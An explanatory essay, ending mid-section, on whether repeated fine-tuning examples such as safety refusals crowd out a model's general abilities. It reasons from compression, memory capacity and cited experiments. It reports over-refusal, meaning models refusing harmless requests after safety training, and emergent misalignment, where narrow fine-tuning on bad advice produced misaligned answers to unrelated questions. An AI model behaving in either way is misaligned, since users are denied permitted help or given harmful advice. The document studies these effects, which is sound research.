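# Do repeated fine-tuning examples crowd out a model's general abilities and values?

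## Background: fine-tuning, repetition and counting information in bits

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to set how a model answers questions, what tone it takes and which requests it refuses. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 harmful requests, writes a refusal for each, and trains a model on the set ten times. People then use that model to write code, summarize contracts and plan holidays, none of which appeared in the 1,000 examples. The repeated refusal training may or may not have changed how the model does these tasks.

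The dataset in *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is a real example close to this case. It contains 1,000 harmful requests, each with a safe answer and the reasoning behind it, so its examples are fuller than bare refusals. Wang and colleagues trained five models on it for five epochs (full passes through the dataset). The models' average score rose by 40 points on four safety tests and fell by 1.1 points on five tests of mathematics, coding and expert knowledge. On the latter tests, a 7-billion-parameter model lost 3.0 points, while the largest, with 32 billion, gained 1.3. Wang and colleagues also found that the models refused some harmless requests. Their main runs all used five epochs, so the results cannot show what one epoch or ten would have done.

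### How the training works

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. Fine-tuning on refusals works the same way. The request is the given text, and training raises the probability of each token of the refusal in turn.

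Training makes one of these adjustments for each batch of examples. With batches of 128, as in the *STAR-1* runs, 1,000 examples produce eight adjustments per epoch, or about 80 over ten epochs. The learning rate, which the developer chooses, controls how large each adjustment is.

Developers often mix safety examples with ordinary ones. The mixing ratio is the share of all training tokens that comes from one dataset. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) combined 256 safety examples with 1,024 general ones, so one in five examples was a safety example. The share by tokens could be quite different. If each safety example had 50 tokens and each general one had 200 (round numbers, for illustration), the safety data would make up about 6 percent of the tokens. Showing the safety examples ten times for every showing of the rest would raise their share to 38 percent. Repeating a dataset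 inside a mix therefore also raises its mixing ratio, and if both change in an experiment, researchers can't tell which one caused the result.

Some developers train only a small added set of weights and leave the original ones fixed, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *LoRA Without Regret*, by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells fine-tuning tools, writes the updated weights as W′ = W + γBA, where W is one of the model's original tables of numbers, B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W, and γ is a constant. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds nearly 17 million numbers, while B and A at width 8 hold about 65,000 in total. The 2021 paper that introduced the method, *LoRA*, reported up to 10,000 times fewer trained weights for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

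LoRA keeps the original weights fixed, but the model's behaviour can still change because its output depends on the sum W′. LoRA is reputed to cause less forgetting, which is the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) traces that reputation partly to the choice of learning rate. In its comparisons, training all the weights at a lower rate could produce more learning and less forgetting than LoRA.

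### Training loss as a code length

Training lowers a model's loss, which has an exact meaning in bits. Imagine a sender and a receiver who hold identical copies of a model. The sender can compress a text by using short codes for tokens that the model rates as likely and long codes for the rest. A token with probability p ideally takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit if p is 1/2, two bits if it is 1/4, and ten bits if it is 1/1,024. Arithmetic coding comes within a bit or two of the total for a whole message. The usual training loss is this same total, so lowering the loss is the same task as shortening the compressed text, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains.

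Take the refusal "I can't help with that", with each word counted as one token and invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability before fine-tuning | Bits | Probability after | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1/4 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| can't | 1/16 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| help | 1/2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| with | 1/2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| that | 1/2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Whole sentence | 1/512 | 9 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

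In the table, fine-tuning reduces the loss on the sentence from 9 bits to about three quarters of a bit. (Software often reports loss in nats, which use natural logarithms; one bit is 0.69 nats.) Repeating the example for more epochs can reduce its loss by at most the remaining 0.76 bits. The gradient from the example shrinks as the probabilities approach 1, though it never reaches zero.

### Description length

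We have assumed so far that the receiver already has the model. If it doesn't, the sender must transmit the model too, which gives the two-part code. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald (2004) writes the description length of data D under a rule H as L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the rule and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data given that rule. The best rule minimizes this sum.

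The 20 digits 0001 0001 0001 0001 0001 take 20 bits to write out. The rule "repeat 0001 five times" takes about 7, four for the pattern and three for the count, if the sender and receiver have agreed on the format. Each digit that breaks the pattern adds 5 bits to give its position, so one exception brings the total to 12, two to 17 and three to 22. With three exceptions, writing out the digits takes fewer bits than using the rule.

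A model's weights can take up many more bits than the data they are used to compress. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 percent of its original size. When they counted the model's weights as part of the message, the figure rose to 1,409 percent.

A sender has to describe the rule only once, but the bits needed to send the data grow with every new example. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) therefore predicts that a learner with little data will settle on a simple rule. It will move to a more complicated one only when there is enough data for the bits saved on the examples to outweigh the extra bits needed to describe the rule. The paper tested this on altered images of handwritten digits, where a network could rely on the digit's shape, its colour or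 a faint watermark. As the amount of data changed, the features the networks used changed as predicted.

That evidence is about small image classifiers. Although loss provably equals code length, the idea that training finds the shortest two-part description is a hypothesis. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether a preference for simplicity explains the success of networks with enough weights to memorize their whole training set. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), the known correspondences between prediction and compression do not yet provide guarantees for actual large language models.

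Repeating a dataset barely increases its description length, so ten copies contain hardly more information than one. Grünwald gives the example of a string of 10,000 digits that consists of 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. With the 1,000 refusals, the second to tenth epochs add no new examples, but they push the model further to fit the ones it has already seen.

### Rate and distortion

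A two-part code reproduces the data exactly, but much everyday compression is lossy. An MP3 file, for example, drops frequencies that people can rarely hear. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, treat the training of language models as lossy compression. Exact storage is implausible because the models are so much smaller than their training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, cite a model that takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk and was trained on about 7 terabytes of text.

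The trade-off is between rate, the number of bits kept about a source, and distortion, the error that remains after rebuilding the source from those bits. For example, three bits can record three tosses of a fair coin exactly. One bit can record which face came up more often, and the receiver then guesses that face for all three tosses. This guess is entirely right for two of the eight possible outcomes and gets one toss wrong in the other six, so the average error is 25 percent. With no bits, the receiver gets half the tosses wrong on average.

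Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, apply the same reasoning to facts. If a question has ten equally likely answers and no pattern links one question to another, storing an answer exactly takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A memory of 160 bits then holds about 48 such facts. For K possible answers and an error rate D, the lowest possible rate is

R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1),

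where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D), the uncertainty in bits about whether a given answer is wrong. Put 96 facts into the same 160 bits, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 26 percent or so, even though the learner has seen every one of them.

A learner with a full memory can ignore new facts and keep what it has, so this does not prove that new material must push out old. Wang, Xu and Guo stress that finite memory alone need not make an ideal learner worse as data grows. The learner does get worse if something forces all the facts to share the limited memory.

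### Memorization and generalization

Memorization means storing what is particular to an example, beyond what the general pattern would predict. A model's ability to produce a training example does not prove that it memorized it. Morris and colleagues give the case of a training question that asks for 2 to the power of 100. The answer has 31 digits, yet a model that can multiply will produce it without ever having seen the question. That is generalization. For memorization, they trained models on random strings of bits, where no rule helps and the only way to predict the string is to have stored it. (They used such strings to estimate how much a model can hold, about 3.6 bits per parameter.)

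A model fine-tuned on refusals may learn to refuse people who ask for help with a poisoning, and it may also learn the exact wording of a particular refusal in the training data.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how much of the information a model learns in training helps it on new examples. A sender transmits the training answers to a receiver one at a time, and after each answer both train their copies of the model on it in the same way. The total message length is the sum of the model's losses on each example before it trains on that example, so it can be calculated from the first epoch. Thinking Machines treats this total as an upper bound on the bits needed to memorize a dataset, and estimates it at around one bit per token for typical language data. Donoway and colleagues then subtract the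 bits the trained model would need to encode the same number of new examples. The remainder is their measure of useful information. It is close to zero when the answers are random, because learning one random answer doesn't help the model predict another.

Fresh examples here come from the same source as the training set. For the 1,000 refusals, they would be additional harmful requests, so even a perfect count of this kind would not show how fine-tuning affected the model's coding or its advice on holidays.

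### What "crowding out" could mean

Someone who worries that the refusals will crowd out everything else may mean that the model will lose abilities it used to have. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a possible instance. The experiment taught models to decline both harmful requests and questions whose answers they did not know. Models that received the safety training first ended up with substantially lower general capability and gave fewer correct factual answers, while models trained in the opposite order kept their general capability and factual accuracy. The paper suggests that refusal training had suppressed answering broadly, so it is unclear how much ability the models lost. A test that marks every refusal as a wrong answer cannot distinguish lost knowledge from a refusal to reply.

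Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. Kim and Kim show a model that, after safety fine-tuning, refused to explain how to blow up a house and then how to blow up a balloon. A model can over-refuse without losing ability. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model during fine-tuning and found that the probability of refusal rose early, even for an ordinary prompt, while general capability held up.

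The worry may also be that a model's values change. After training on enough refusals, for example, a model might become more deferential to authority, or quicker to moralize when someone asks for advice about a divorce. It would still answer, and as competently as before, so tests of skill and of refusal would both miss the change. The evaluations in *STAR-1* measured safety, reasoning and over-refusal, so they would not have detected it.

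### Four views

Researchers' findings and theories suggest four views of what happens to a model like the one in the opening case. More than one may be true of the same model.

1. Memorizing the repeated examples uses up capacity, the most information about its training data that a model can store, and so leaves less room for everything else.
2. A broad rule such as "refuse anything that sounds risky" is a cheaper description of the demonstrations than a list of them, so the model learns the rule and applies it out-of-domain, on kinds of request that the set does not contain.
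3. The small safety set is itself the likeliest casualty, because a model short of space or training time spends few bits on rare data.
4. Repetition is mostly harmless within ordinary limits, and often helps the model learn what the examples have in common.

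## The first view: memorizing repeated examples uses up capacity

When training shows a model the same 1,000 refusals over and over, the model can reliably lower its loss by storing their exact wording. On the first view, if the model has no spare capacity, storing that wording uses capacity that supported its general ability, which then gets worse.

The argument is easiest to follow with an ideal learner, which real training only approximates. An ideal learner always uses its storage in whatever way lowers the training loss most.

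### How an ideal learner spends its bits

Language models train on log loss, under which each bit stored about a fact reduces the loss by one bit every time that fact occurs. For example, if a fact has 16 equally likely answers, a learner that has stored nothing about it gives each answer a probability of 1/16 and has a loss of log₂ 16, or 4 bits, at each occurrence. Storing one bit rules out half the answers and cuts the loss to 3 bits, and storing four bits cuts it to zero.

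Suppose fact i occurs nᵢ times in training, its answer contains Hᵢ bits, and the learner stores mᵢ of them. The total loss is

L = Σ nᵢ(Hᵢ − mᵢ),

where no mᵢ can exceed Hᵢ, and all of them together cannot exceed the storage B. Moving one bit of storage from fact j to fact i changes the total by nⱼ − nᵢ, so the move pays whenever i occurs more often than j. The best plan is to store the most frequent fact in full, then the next most frequent, and so on until the storage runs out.

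Now let training show 100 general facts once each and 100 repeated facts ten times each. With 16 possible answers per fact, each group contains 400 bits. A learner with 400 bits of storage has these options, among others:

| Use of the 400 bits | Loss on general facts | Loss on repeated facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on general facts | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Half on each group | 200 | 2,000 | 2,200 |
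| All on repeated facts | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The ideal learner stores only the repeated facts, so it guesses at every general one and gets 94 percent of them wrong, although it saw them all in training. It would store the same facts if the repeated ones were shown twice instead of ten times, because any advantage in frequency is enough for them to take up all the capacity.

With 800 bits of storage, the learner stores both the general facts and the repeated ones, whether training shows the repeated facts ten times or a thousand. With 600 bits, the general facts get only 200, half of what they need. Repetition determines which facts are left out, but some have to be left out only when there isn't enough storage for both groups.

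The argument is weaker for general ability, which includes rules as well as facts. Suppose a rule takes 50 bits to store and saves one bit of loss on each of 1,000 different examples. It saves 20 bits of loss per stored bit, so a fact would have to occur more than 20 times to displace it. Grammar and basic arithmetic help with so many examples that they should be very hard to displace. An ideal learner short of space would first give up knowledge it rarely uses, such as the birthplace of a minor poet. The first view therefore predicts that rare knowledge will suffer before fluency does.

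### If training counted wrong answers instead

The winner-takes-all result depends on log loss. If the learner instead minimizes wrong answers, weighting each one by how often its fact occurs, the rate formula from the background section gives a more gradual trade-off. With 400 bits for 200 facts, or 2 bits per fact, the lowest possible error rate is about 29 percent when all the facts occur equally often. The table shows what happens as one group becomes more frequent.

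| Showings of each repeated fact per showing of a general one | Best plan under log loss | Best plan when counting errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any split is equally good | 29% of both groups wrong |
| 2 | No repeated facts wrong, 94% of general facts wrong | 10% of repeated facts wrong, 56% of general facts wrong |
| 10 | No repeated facts wrong, 94% of general facts wrong | 0.4% of repeated facts wrong, 87% of general facts wrong |

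The trade-off is smoother because the last few errors take the most bits to remove. At an error rate of 1 percent, removing one more error takes about twice as many bits as it does at 29 percent. At some point, those bits are more useful for the general facts.

Language models train on log loss, so the sharper result applies to isolated facts. In practice, models also learn patterns, and each additional bit of capacity used for patterns tends to reduce the loss less than the one before. The trade-off is therefore more gradual for patterns, even under log loss.

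In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang and colleagues looked for signs of limited storage in actual language models. They made up names, assigned each name one of ten labels at random, and used LoRA to teach the pairs to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. As they added pairs, the model made more errors on the pairs it had been taught. Wider LoRA tables, which have more weights to train, delayed this drop in accuracy. Another model began to get reworded questions wrong before it got questions in the original wording wrong. When many questions depended on a few underlying facts, the model could handle more questions before its accuracy fell.

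These results fit the idea that capacity is limited, but the new facts were competing with one another for space in the added weights. Wang and colleagues did not test the first view's claim that memorizing new facts displaces what the model already knew.

### What happens in a mixture

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies the allocation argument to a mixture of facts and ordinary text. It compares training to the knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited size with the most valuable items that fit. Here, a dataset's value is how much the overall loss falls when the model uses one more bit of capacity on it.

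They considered a mixture in which a share r of the training data consists of random facts and the rest is web text. If each fact makes up a fraction p of the facts dataset, one bit spent on it lowers the overall loss by rp. Let F(M) be the lowest loss on web text that a learner can reach with M bits. One more bit spent on web text lowers the overall loss by (1 − r) times the slope of F at that point. The facts are worth storing only if

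rp > (1 − r) · |F′(M)|.

The first bits used for web text are very valuable because they capture patterns that occur everywhere. A small model can use up its capacity on these patterns before the facts become worth storing. In a larger model, the value of another bit on web text eventually drops below rp. The facts all have the same value, so they become worth storing at once. Gu and colleagues therefore predicted that memorization would jump suddenly as either the model or the mixing ratio grows.

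Where the jump comes depends strongly on the model's size. If the loss on web text falls as a power of capacity with exponent α, the threshold ratio is roughly proportional to 1/(pM^(α+1)). Gu and colleagues measured α at about 0.28 for their web text, so doubling a model's capacity would cut the threshold to about 41 percent of its previous value.

They tested the prediction with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. They mixed these with web text and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one set of runs, models with 70 million parameters saw 32 billion tokens, drawn partly from 320,000 biographies:

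| Share of biographies in the mixture | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

Gu and colleagues then trained a 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long at a ratio of 0.2. It still recalled almost none of the facts after about 3,000 exposures to each biography. A 410-million-parameter model, trained on a larger set of biographies at the same ratio, also recalled almost nothing after about 200 exposures to each.

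Similar jumps appeared as model size increased. In a much smaller experiment, *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports that a model with 1,930 parameters recalled 8 percent of a list of capital cities, while one with 6,220 recalled them all. Gu and colleagues also found thresholds for a simple skill, calculating the slope of a line through two points, so the effect is not confined to recalling facts.

A drop in general ability is, on its own, weak evidence of memorization. When biographies made up 30 percent of the training mixture, a model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of them, yet its average accuracy on general tests was about 2 percent lower than that of a model trained on web text alone. Memorization can hardly explain the decline if the model stored so few biographies. Both models received the same total amount of training, so the one trained on biographies saw 30 percent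 less web text and may have done worse because it had less practice on everything else.

Gu and colleagues also discarded some of the biographies while keeping the mixing ratio fixed, so the remaining ones were repeated more often. Recall across the original set rose from almost nothing to as much as 40 percent, and general performance stayed within the limit they had set. More repetition led to more memorization, as the allocation argument predicts. General performance fell more with the higher mixing ratio.

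### Why the share of training matters

We can't infer much from the number of times a model sees an example alone. In the example with 200 facts, showing every fact twice as often would double the loss from each mistake but leave the best allocation unchanged. Similarly, the 3,000 exposures made little difference because the longer run also contained 16 times as much web text, which kept the biographies' share of training at 20 percent.

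Fine-tuning on refusals alone is different because their share, r, is 1, which makes the right-hand side of the inequality zero. Any bit that improves the refusals is then worth more than any bit that only helps with other tasks, however useful those tasks may be to users. Repeating the refusals cannot raise their share further, but it does give training more time to act on this difference.

Some general knowledge remains useful even when a model is fine-tuned only on refusals. The model still needs English grammar to write a refusal, and it needs to know something about poisons to recognize a request for one. Knowledge of French irregular verbs or tax law, however, does not reduce the loss on the refusals. It becomes useful again if a developer mixes ordinary conversations into the training.

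This is the strongest form of the first view, but it describes where an ideal learner would end up. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already contains a great deal of knowledge, and it may stop after 80 adjustments. The loss doesn't reward the model for keeping its knowledge of tax law, but training would erase that knowledge only if storing the refusals required the space or the adjustments damaged it by accident.

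Gu and colleagues tested a closer case by continuing to train existing models on a mixture of general text and real biographies from Wikipedia. They stopped a run if the loss on general text rose by a set amount, and they attribute such rises to forgetting. A 410-million-parameter model reached this limit after 20 billion tokens when biographies made up 20 percent of the mixture. So a model can lose existing knowledge even when 80 percent of its training data is general text, but this took far more training than a few passes through 1,000 refusals.

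### An early experiment on repetition

The best-known evidence for the first view comes from Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022). In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, they trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90 percent of the tokens came from text the model saw only once, and the other 10 percent from a small sample it saw repeatedly. The sample might be 1 percent of the total repeated 10 times, 0.1 percent repeated 100 times, or 0.01 percent repeated 1,000 times. They then measured loss on fresh text from the same sources.

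A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1 percent of the data was repeated around 100 times. It then performed about as well as a model half its size, even though most of its training text was unique. Repeating a larger sample fewer times, or a smaller one many more times, did little damage.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest an explanation that is essentially the allocation argument. The 800-million-parameter model has a typical loss of about 2.0 nats per token, compared with 2.2 for a model half its size. If memorizing the repeated text brings its loss to zero but makes the model half as good at everything else, the average loss is

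0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98.

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours the exchange. The damage is greatest for a medium-sized sample because the model can memorize it but needs much of its capacity to do so. A large sample repeated a few times is too big to memorize, and a tiny one takes up little capacity. The damage also peaked at about the point where loss on the repeated text approached zero.

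The numbers do not fit this explanation very well. The repeated sample contained 100 million tokens. At 2.0 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token, memorizing it would take about 290 million bits. Morris and colleagues estimate that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, which puts half of this model's capacity at 1.4 billion bits. The memorized text would account for only about a fifth of the loss in effective size. This rough comparison suggests that memorization did some of its damage in a way other than using up capacity.

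Hernandez and colleagues found a possible answer in how the models copied text. They gave models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel 11 times in a row and measured how well they predicted it. A good model should predict the later copies easily because it can look back at the earlier ones. Some models trained with only 3 percent repeated data, at the most harmful number of repetitions, did as badly on this task as models a third of their size. On ordinary text, the same amount of repeated data reduced their effective size by at most 15 percent.

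Models do this kind of copying partly with induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Repeated data damaged these heads more than overall performance. On a test of how well they locate the earlier token, 3 percent repeated data had the same effect, on average, as a 32 percent cut in model size.

In the last three appearances of the name "Potters" in the paragraph, a very small model trained on unique text gave more than 97 percent probability to the correct ending after "Pot". A similar model trained with 10 percent repeated data gave it less than 4 percent. Memorizing training text seems to have interfered with copying, a skill that works on any text. Hernandez and colleagues looked inside the small models but found no clear evidence of whether the copying components had become weaker or other components were interfering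 with them.

The damage was also partly reversible. The researchers took models trained on 90 percent repeated data, at the most harmful number of repetitions, and fine-tuned them on unique computer code. These models soon forgot most of the repeated text. For several billion tokens they remained worse than models with a clean start, but they eventually caught up.

The design leaves the role of repetition itself uncertain. Within each set of runs, repeated text made up a fixed share of the training data, so more repetitions also meant a smaller sample of repeated text. The experiment shows which combinations of repetition count and sample size are harmful, but not how repeating one fixed sample more often would change the results.

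### The harmful range for an 8-billion-parameter model

The harmful number of repetitions was lower for larger models. With 122 repetitions, models showed almost no damage until they reached about 100 million parameters. With 1,220, the damage was greatest between 10 million and 100 million parameters and had partly receded at 1 billion. Hernandez and colleagues described the edges of this range with the formula

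E = kNᵃ,

where E is the number of epochs on the repeated sample and N is the number of parameters. The edges are the points where the damage reaches half its maximum. For the lower edge, k is 4.2 million and a is −0.56. For the upper edge, k is 51 million and a is −0.50.

| Parameters | Lower edge (epochs) | Upper edge (epochs) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 43 | 1,800 |
| 8 billion | 12 | 570 |

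For an 8-billion-parameter model, the harmful range is about 12 to 570 epochs. Ten epochs on a safety set would fall just below that range, and the five used for *STAR-1* would fall well below it. There are good reasons not to treat the range as a safety limit for fine-tuning.

The size of the repeated sample matters most. In a run of 100 billion tokens with 10 percent repeated data, 12 epochs correspond to a sample of about 830 million tokens, and 570 epochs to one of about 18 million. A set of 1,000 refusals with 50 tokens each has only 50,000 tokens. It would have to appear 200,000 times to fill 10 percent of such a run, which is far above the upper end of the range, 570 epochs. By Hernandez and colleagues' explanation, the damage should then be small because the refusals take up so little capacity.

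The models were also learning from scratch, so memorization was competing with copying skills that were still forming. A model that is ready for fine-tuning already has those skills. Fine-tuning is also much shorter and often uses only the new data, while the fits cover cases where repeated data made up 3 to 90 percent of the training data.

Even for pretraining, 8 billion parameters is well beyond the model sizes that Hernandez and colleagues used for their fits. They warn that the edges are not very precise and could move with a different setup. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens, which is little for a large model by later standards, and did not test methods that limit overfitting, such as early stopping. The text they repeated was an ordinary sample of the training data, whereas a set of refusals is much more uniform, so a model may need to store far less about each example.

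### What newer work on compression adds

Several newer papers treat training as a problem of limited storage. They support the idea that memorized examples and general knowledge share the same capacity, but some suggest that general knowledge takes priority.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) divides what a model stores into structure, such as grammar and logic, and random facts, which can't be predicted from anything else. If the two are independent, the bits stored about random facts cannot exceed the model's total capacity minus the bits stored about structure. Guo and Li argue that capacity goes to structure first, because structure lowers the loss on so much of the training data, and random facts get what remains.

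Experiments by Morris and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they trained models on increasingly large sets of ordinary text, memorization rose until the models were about at capacity, then fell. They presume that general knowledge had replaced details of individual examples. If so, the exact wording of a refusal should be among the first things a model loses when it runs short of capacity.

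That priority depends on what the training data contains. Grammar and many kinds of reasoning are useful in nearly every pretraining document. In a dataset of only refusals, stock refusal phrases occur constantly and most other knowledge never comes up. The same priority that protects general knowledge during pretraining could then cause the model to lose some of it, though neither paper tested this.

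Guo and Li also found that too little storage can cause a different kind of error. They consider a learner that must tell a limited number of true statements from a vast number of plausible false ones. They prove that under log loss, the most efficient approach is to be equally confident about all the true statements and some fraction q of the false ones. This takes log₂(1/q) bits per true statement. With 2 bits for each, the learner accepts a quarter of the false statements.

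In experiments with small models and random strings of letters, Guo and Li varied the weight that training gave to the true strings. Raising the weight, which is similar to repeating the strings more often, improved recall but made the models accept many more false strings. If a model stored a list of forbidden requests in this way, a shortage of capacity would make it refuse requests that were not on the list, without necessarily losing its knowledge of chemistry or French. This is only an analogy, since harmful requests, unlike random strings, have a great deal in common.

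*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the information that a model keeps about its training data into general rules, facts that the rules cannot predict, and a record of which examples it was trained on. The record has no use outside the training set. If repetition increases it, less capacity remains for the rules and facts.

Xu and colleagues tested the competition between rules and facts on small models. The data contained basic facts and others that followed from them by rules, such as the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother. When the number of rules increased, models of a given size accepted more false statements about the basic facts. The effect was weaker in larger models. This shows that learning rules can leave less room for facts, but the first view requires the reverse, that memorizing facts leaves less room for rules. The experiments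 did not measure how well the models had kept the rules. Xu and colleagues also note that their limits on storage do not determine how training divides the space.

Conklin and colleagues examined much larger models. They estimated how much information a model's internal activity carries about the text it has read, and how much of that information helps predict what comes next. During pretraining, models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters first took in information and then discarded much of what was unnecessary. A model with 1 billion parameters failed to do the discarding. Across 47 models, those that carried less unnecessary information tended to do better on tests of general ability, with a correlation of 0.52. This fits the claim that unnecessary information reduces general ability, although a correlation cannot show that it caused the lower scores.

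Conklin and colleagues' results on later training support the first view less. Training models to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer could increase the information they held about those preferences, but it hardly changed the total amount of information they held about the text. The researchers conclude that pretraining does the broad compression and later training edits the result. They did not vary how often the later training repeated its examples, so a small, heavily repeated set could still have a different effect.

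## The second view: a few demonstrations are learned as a broad rule

On the second view, repeated refusals do damage because the model stores too little about them, rather than too much, as on the first view. The model learns something as short as "refuse", which isn't limited to poisons or weapons and so also applies to a question about tax law. This could happen in a model with plenty of spare capacity, and after a single epoch.

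### Why a short rule wins when examples are few

Marty and colleagues put the trade-off between simple and complicated rules into a formula. Their ideal learner picks the rule p that minimizes

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to state the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of bits per example that the rule wastes compared with the best possible prediction. Only the second term grows with the data, so a crude rule can win on a small dataset and lose on a larger one.

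Their networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. In one version, the digit's shape always gave the right answer and its colour gave it 75 percent of the time. Using colour alone takes an extra h(0.25), or 0.81, bits per image to specify the labels. If the rule for reading shapes takes 400 bits more to state than the rule for colour (an invented figure), colour gives the shorter total description up to about 490 images, and shape does beyond that. If colour is right only 60 percent of the time, the switch comes at about 410 images.

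To predict the real switching points, the researchers had to measure L(p). They trained fresh networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature predicted the answer, then added up the extra loss before the networks had learned that feature. By this measure, a rule is short if a network learns it from few examples. They then trained other networks on images with all the features present. To see which features these networks relied on, the researchers shuffled one feature at a time and measured the drop in accuracy.

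In a second version, colour was useless on its own and shape gave the correct answer only 85 percent of the time. A watermark at the edge of each image showed which of two colour codes applied, so a network that memorized all 100 watermarks could use colour to get every answer right. The networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermarks when trained on more. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden jump.

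Unlike a language model in fine-tuning, these networks had fewer than a million weights, started from random values and answered a yes-or-no question. Marty and colleagues also point out that real tasks contain many features that each predict part of the answer. Their experiment is good evidence that this trade-off can govern what a network learns, but it gives no numbers for a language model. It also doesn't settle anything about repetition, because the networks saw their images over several epochs, while N in the theory counts only distinct images.

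### Three rules that fit the same refusals

Marty and colleagues did not study refusals, so this example is an extrapolation from their objective, with invented numbers. It counts only the decision to refuse or answer, not the wording. Suppose a model that answers everything trains on 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. It could learn to refuse everything, to refuse only harmful requests, or to refuse only the 1,000 requests, stored as a list. Picking out one request from a million takes about 20 bits, so the list of 1,000 takes about 20,000 bits.

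| Rule | Bits to state it | Total, refusals only | Total with 5 harmless requests added | Total with 10 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 5 | 5 | 50 | 86 |
| Refuse when harmful | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Refuse what is on the list | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

When the examples are all refusals, all three rules get every example right. None of them needs extra bits to encode the data, so the shortest rule is preferred. More epochs don't change this, because repeating the examples adds no bits for any of the rules.

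A short rule that fits 1,000 examples is unlikely to do so by luck, because there are very few short rules. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that at most 2ᵏ rules can have a description of k bits or fewer. This is a good reason to trust the rule "refuse everything" on further harmful requests from the same source, but it gives no reason to trust it on requests for recipes.

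Adding a few harmless requests with ordinary answers can make "refuse when harmful" the better rule. With five of them in the set, the best version of "refuse everything" gives refusal a probability of 1,000 in 1,005, and encoding the data under it takes 45 bits. With ten, it takes 81 bits, which is more than the 55 extra bits needed to state "refuse when harmful". Repetition now helps too, even without new examples. A second epoch on the set with five harmless requests doubles the 45 bits to 91, which is also more than 55.

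In practice, models seldom learn to refuse everything. The models in *STAR-1* trained only on harmful requests, yet their average score on tests of ability barely fell. It would have collapsed if they had learned to refuse everything. But the *STAR-1* examples included reasoning, which may have made it easier to learn that harm was the reason to refuse than it would be from refusals alone.

### Rules based on the topic

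A model could learn a rule that falls between refusing everything and refusing what is harmful, such as "refuse anything that sounds dangerous". Examples of it answering requests for poems and holiday plans are consistent with this rule, because those requests don't sound dangerous. A developer needs examples of it answering harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program, to exclude this rule.

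Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, ran a closely similar experiment with bad advice in place of refusals. They were studying emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice, mixed with 1,080 ordinary requests with good answers. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to at most 5.6 percent of unrelated questions. The rate rose as high as 58 percent when the question followed a sentence about the user's situation, such as a medical problem.

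Mai and Kaczér explain this as a shortcut. In the training data, a user who described a medical situation always got a bad answer, so the model could predict a bad answer from the description without considering the user's request. To break the link, the researchers replaced half of the ordinary examples with copies of the other half, adding a sentence about a user's situation to each copy but keeping the good answer. The table gives the share of misaligned answers when a test question included a sentence about the domain.

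| Ordinary examples in the mix | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half as many, each shown twice | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
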